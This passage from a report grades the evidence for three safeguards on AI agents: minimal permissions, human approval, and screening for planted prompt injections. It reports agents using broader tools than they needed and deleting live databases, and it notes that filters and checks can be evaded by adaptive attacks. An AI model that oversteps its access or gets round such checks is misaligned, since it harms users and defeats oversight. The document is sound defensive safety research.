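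The threshold for all three claims is that the safeguard must prevent at least a quarter of the harm it targets. A bank might want half, and a real panel would have set the figure in advance.

The threshold is relative because nobody knows how often agents do harm in ordinary use. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events in *The Agent Incident Registry*, but they warn against using it to estimate failure rates or how well controls work.

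### Restricted permissions

The claim is that giving an agent only the access its task needs prevents at least a quarter of the harm it would do with wider access. The argument for it has four steps:

- **An agent can't use access it doesn't have.** Software enforces this by design, but an instruction to the agent does not.
- **Agents use access they don't need.** Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this in 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three broader ones, and any of the six could do the job. The narrow tools sometimes failed with passing faults such as connection errors. Six of 11 models used a broader tool in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 tasks, and in 35 of those it had already tried two narrow tools.
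- **Unneeded access leads to harm.** In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), attacks on agents running GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded more than 90% of the time in one of two set-ups. Accidents are more common in the public record. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, examined 72 incidents that did real harm. In 44 of them, the main cause was that the agent acted on the wrong target or had authority that nobody had limited.
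- **Someone works out in advance what access the task needs and sets it correctly.** This is an assumption, and it is the weakest step.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to testing the whole claim. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents as 108 offline simulations, each with a matched control that lacked only the hazard blamed in the report. One simulation was based on an incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database. In the simulation, the agent's software tests used the live database, and models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the records survived in all 15 sessions.

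Across all the simulations, five models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions. For about half of the simulations, the researchers also tried protections taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. One group, which they call tool-layer checks, includes limited-scope credentials, lists of permitted or forbidden actions, and spending caps. With these checks, agents did harm in 26 of 730 sessions, or 3.6%.

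The evidence starts at high, because the same models attempted the same tasks with and without protection. It loses one level for risk of bias, because the 18% to 33% covers all 108 simulations, while the 3.6% covers only those with tool-layer checks. In 51 of the 108, none of the five models did harm in the main runs even without protection. If many of the protected simulations were among those 51, the checks would look effective without having prevented much.

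The grade drops another level for indirectness, because the researchers chose each check after learning what had gone wrong, while a company has to choose its checks before anything goes wrong. This is the same doubt raised by the assumed step in the argument, so it counts only once. Using simulations doesn't lower the grade further, since permission settings should work the same way in a real system.

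Inconsistency is no reason to rate down, since the rate of harm with checks was between 2% and 5% for every model. Imprecision is harder to judge. A trial would need about 690 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction from a harm rate of 25%, so 730 is just enough, although repeated runs of one simulation provide less information than separate simulations. Publication bias isn't a strong concern, because university researchers ran the study and took the checks from other people's reports.

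The result is **low certainty**. The argument from mechanism also gives low certainty, because such an argument can be rated no higher than its weakest step.

Low certainty normally means a conditional recommendation. But GRADE allows a strong recommendation when two options are equally good and one may do harm. This exception applies if a company has good evidence that an agent does its job equally well with less access.

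How a company restricts access matters too. When Wang and colleagues adapted the simulations to get around tool-layer checks, agents did harm in 98 of 352 sessions. The checks that failed mostly recognised actions by their form, and the adapted simulations changed only that form. This is a reason to remove access altogether where possible instead of listing forbidden commands.

### Human approval

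The claim is that requiring a person's approval before an agent takes irreversible actions prevents at least a quarter of the harmful ones, compared with letting the agent act without approval.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, using one of four types of prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day, and 34 of them approved or denied every action.

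| Study | People who saw ordinary prompts | Requests they should have refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 60% |

The figure may be low because people approve prompts without reading them. Anthropic reports that in real use, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't approve everything automatically. In the study of testers, the share who refused the dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have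 been faster clickers to begin with.

Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. Hossain and colleagues cite older research showing that people tend to accept familiar-looking consent dialogs without much thought.

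The incident registry's comparison of harm rates has to be left out because the gap mostly reflects how each kind of event came to light. Actual harm occurred in 8% of the records on approval-gated agents and 54% of those on fully autonomous agents. But Kumar and colleagues explain that nearly all the records on approval-gated agents are vulnerabilities and demonstrations by researchers, which seldom involve real victims.

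The evidence starts at high even though the three studies had no group without approval. Without an approval step, every action the agent proposed would have run, so the share that people refused is the share that approval prevented. The steps from there are:

- **Risk of bias: no change.** Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with its own automated check, so a poor result for people suited the company. But the outcome was a recorded click, which leaves little room for slanted scoring.
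- **Inconsistency: down two levels.** The largest study is well below the threshold of a quarter, and the other two are well above it. People may be more alert when bad requests are common, but no study varied how common they were, and the participants, tasks and types of harm also differed.
- **Indirectness: down one level.** Participants had none of their own data at stake. They also judged many actions that could be undone, whereas the recommendation is to ask only about irreversible ones. The closest match is one item in the study by Yan, the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, which 22 of 34 people refused.
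- **Imprecision: no change.** The main problem is the disagreement between the studies, and rating down for a wide combined interval would count it twice.
- **Publication bias: no change.** There is no particular sign of missing studies, though three are too few to check.

The resulting grade is **very low certainty**. People refused some harmful actions in every study, so approval certainly stops some, but the grade reflects doubt about whether it stops enough.

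Wang and colleagues simulated a perfect reviewer, a user who approved only actions that the task called for, and agents did no harm in 135 sessions. But one model completed 26% of its tasks with this reviewer, down from 40% without any protection.

The recommendation is conditional and suits actions that are few and serious. Better approval prompts may help. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 33% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of events, and 24% when the prompt stated the combined consequence of the agent's actions. The difference between 33% and 24% could be due to chance. When the prompt stated the consequence, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people approved 86% of legitimate requests instead of 92%.

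Standing rules look less promising. In Yan's study, one group set rules in advance for whether the agent could spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve or reject each action. Some of the group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

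A company choosing between a human reviewer and an automated check needs a claim that compares the two with each other, not with an unguarded agent. In the study of testers, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. An earlier version did somewhat worse on real cases. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

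### Screening for planted instructions

An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and an agent that reads them may follow them instead of its user's. A screening tool checks this content before the agent reads it, and removes suspicious text or adds a warning. The claim is that screening prevents at least a quarter of the attacks that would succeed against the same agent without it.

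*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) compared several defences on InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants instructions in the results an agent's tools return. Two filters, DataFilter and PromptArmor, reduced the success rate of attacks to nearly zero. PromptGuard and DataSentinel, which try to detect attacks, helped only a little. The researchers who ran the comparison had also developed DataFilter.

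Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Attacks on three Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time without extra safeguards and never with Claude Code's auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 6% with the Auto-review mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

These figures support screening less strongly than they appear to. Even without safeguards, the Claude models resisted nearly every attack, so there were very few successful attacks left for safeguards to prevent. Auto mode also combines screening with a check on the agent's actions, and Auto-review is a permission mode, so neither result isolates the effect of screening.

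Defences generally do much worse when attackers adapt to them, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found for several detectors. Benchmarks with fixed attacks don't measure this drop.

The evidence starts at high because testers ran the same agents with and without the defences. It loses one level for inconsistency because some filters stopped nearly everything and some detectors stopped little. A framework that recommended one tested filter by name could avoid this downgrade, but advice to "screen content" covers all the filters and detectors.

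The evidence loses another level for indirectness because real attackers can adapt and the benchmark is narrow. Kumar and colleagues found that InjecAgent's 1,054 cases cover only three of the 12 types of system in their registry. The evidence loses only one level, not two, because many real attackers probably reuse known methods without studying the filter they face.

The evidence loses no points for imprecision because the benchmark has many cases and the best filters have a large effect. Developers tested their own products or commissioned the tests, which raises some suspicion of publication bias, but the tests were not small. Risk of bias is also acceptable, since a program can score an attack by checking whether the agent carried it out.

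The result is **low certainty**, and the recommendation is conditional. Even a perfect filter would address only a small part of the reported harm. Of the 72 harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues examined, two involved planted instructions and 62 had no attacker. The true share could be higher because victims may overlook some attacks. Even so, screening should supplement restricted permissions rather than replace them.

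Warnings about ordinary hazards might prevent more harm. Wang and colleagues selected simulations in which agents nearly always did harm, then added a note to each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence (for example, that running the tests would delete the live database). Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other four models did harm in at most 62% of sessions. With an irrelevant note of the same length, the rates were 83% to 98%. The researchers knew each hazard when they wrote the notes, but a real tool would have to find it.

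### The evidence profile

The table below adapts the evidence profile described in *GRADE guidelines 1* (2011). It has a column for each recommendation instead of a row for each outcome, and adds rows for the date, the models and what would change the grade.

| | Restricted permissions | Human approval | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Wider access | No approval | No screening |
| Main evidence | Simulated incidents, and a four-step argument | Three studies of people's decisions | Benchmark tests of filters, and one commissioned test |
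| Effect | Harm in 3.6% of sessions with checks, against 18% to 33% in an unmatched comparison | People refused 14%, 45% and 60% of bad requests | Almost no successful attacks with two filters, but little benefit from two detectors |
| Starting level | High | High | High |
| Risk of bias | −1: unmatched comparison | 0 | 0 |
| Inconsistency | 0 | −2: results far apart on both sides of the threshold | −1: filters differ widely |
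| Indirectness | −1: checks chosen with hindsight | −1: nothing at stake, and many reversible actions | −1: fixed attacks on few types of system |
| Imprecision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publication bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Certainty** | **Low** | **Very low** | **Low** |
| **Recommendation** | **Strong if the agent works as well with less access, otherwise conditional** | **Conditional** | **Conditional** |
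| Graded | 5 December 2026 | 5 December 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
| Models covered | GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash | The result depends mainly on people | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol, in the commissioned test |
| What would change the grade | Harm rates with and without checks in the same simulations | A study of people reviewing their own agents, with few prompts and rare dangerous requests | Tests of screening alone, on current models, against attackers who adapt |
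| Expires | 5 December 2027 | 5 December 2027 | 5 March 2027 |

The grade for permissions would be the easiest to improve because it would require no new tests. Wang and colleagues have released their session logs, which someone could use to compare the same simulations with and without checks. If the difference held up, the evidence would regain the level it lost for risk of bias.

*AutoDojo* (2026) makes some progress on the evidence for screening. The benchmark generates attacks against ten defences and measures how many ordinary tasks an agent completes with each defence in place, and a panel needs both results.

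Screening has the shortest expiry date because both attacks and models change quickly. None of the tests covers the newer Claude Fable 5.2.

### What a framework could print

GRADE has separate guidance on wording, Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019), *GRADE guidelines 26*. The sentences below use GRADE's usual verbs for each level.

- **Permissions:** "Give each agent only the access its task needs (strong recommendation if the agent works as well with less access, otherwise conditional). This may prevent at least a quarter of the harm that agents do with wider access (low certainty: simulated incidents, with restrictions chosen afterwards)."
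- **Approval:** "Consider requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions that are few and serious (conditional recommendation). It is very uncertain whether approval prevents at least a quarter of harmful actions (very low certainty: people refused 14% to 60% of bad requests in three studies)."
- **Screening:** "Consider screening outside content for planted instructions, in addition to restricting access (conditional recommendation). Screening may prevent at least a quarter of such attacks (low certainty: filters vary, and most do worse when attackers adapt)."

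### Where a second grader might disagree

Another grader would most likely dispute lowering the permissions evidence one level for hindsight. Incident reports are public, so companies already know to keep agents away from live databases, destructive commands and payments. Without that reduction, the evidence would be rated moderate, and the framework would allow graders to write that restricting access "probably prevents" at least a quarter of the harm. A panel could then consider a strong recommendation for more kinds of agent.

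Graders of the approval recommendation would probably disagree about inconsistency, and that could reverse the conclusion. A second grader might accept that people catch a smaller share of dangerous requests when these are rare, and so grade rare and common requests as separate claims. The only evidence for rare requests would then be Anthropic's study, in which people refused 13.6%. The 95% interval is about 12% to 16%, entirely below the threshold of a quarter. After lowering the rating one level for indirectness, the second grader would have moderate certainty that approval prevents *less* than a quarter of harmful actions. Harmful requests are probably rare in most real work, so a framework that adopted this version shouldn't rely on approval as its main protection.

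A second grader might lower the certainty of the screening evidence by two levels for indirectness instead of one, treating the benchmarks as very indirect evidence, like the covid-19 antibody trials after omicron. The case for two levels may be even stronger for screening, because an attacker who studies a filter changes the attack deliberately. The certainty would then be very low, and the framework would have to include a statement that it is "very uncertain" whether screening prevents a quarter of attacks. The panel could still recommend screening conditionally where the burden is small, or it could state that the evidence is insufficient, as the US Preventive Services Task Force does.
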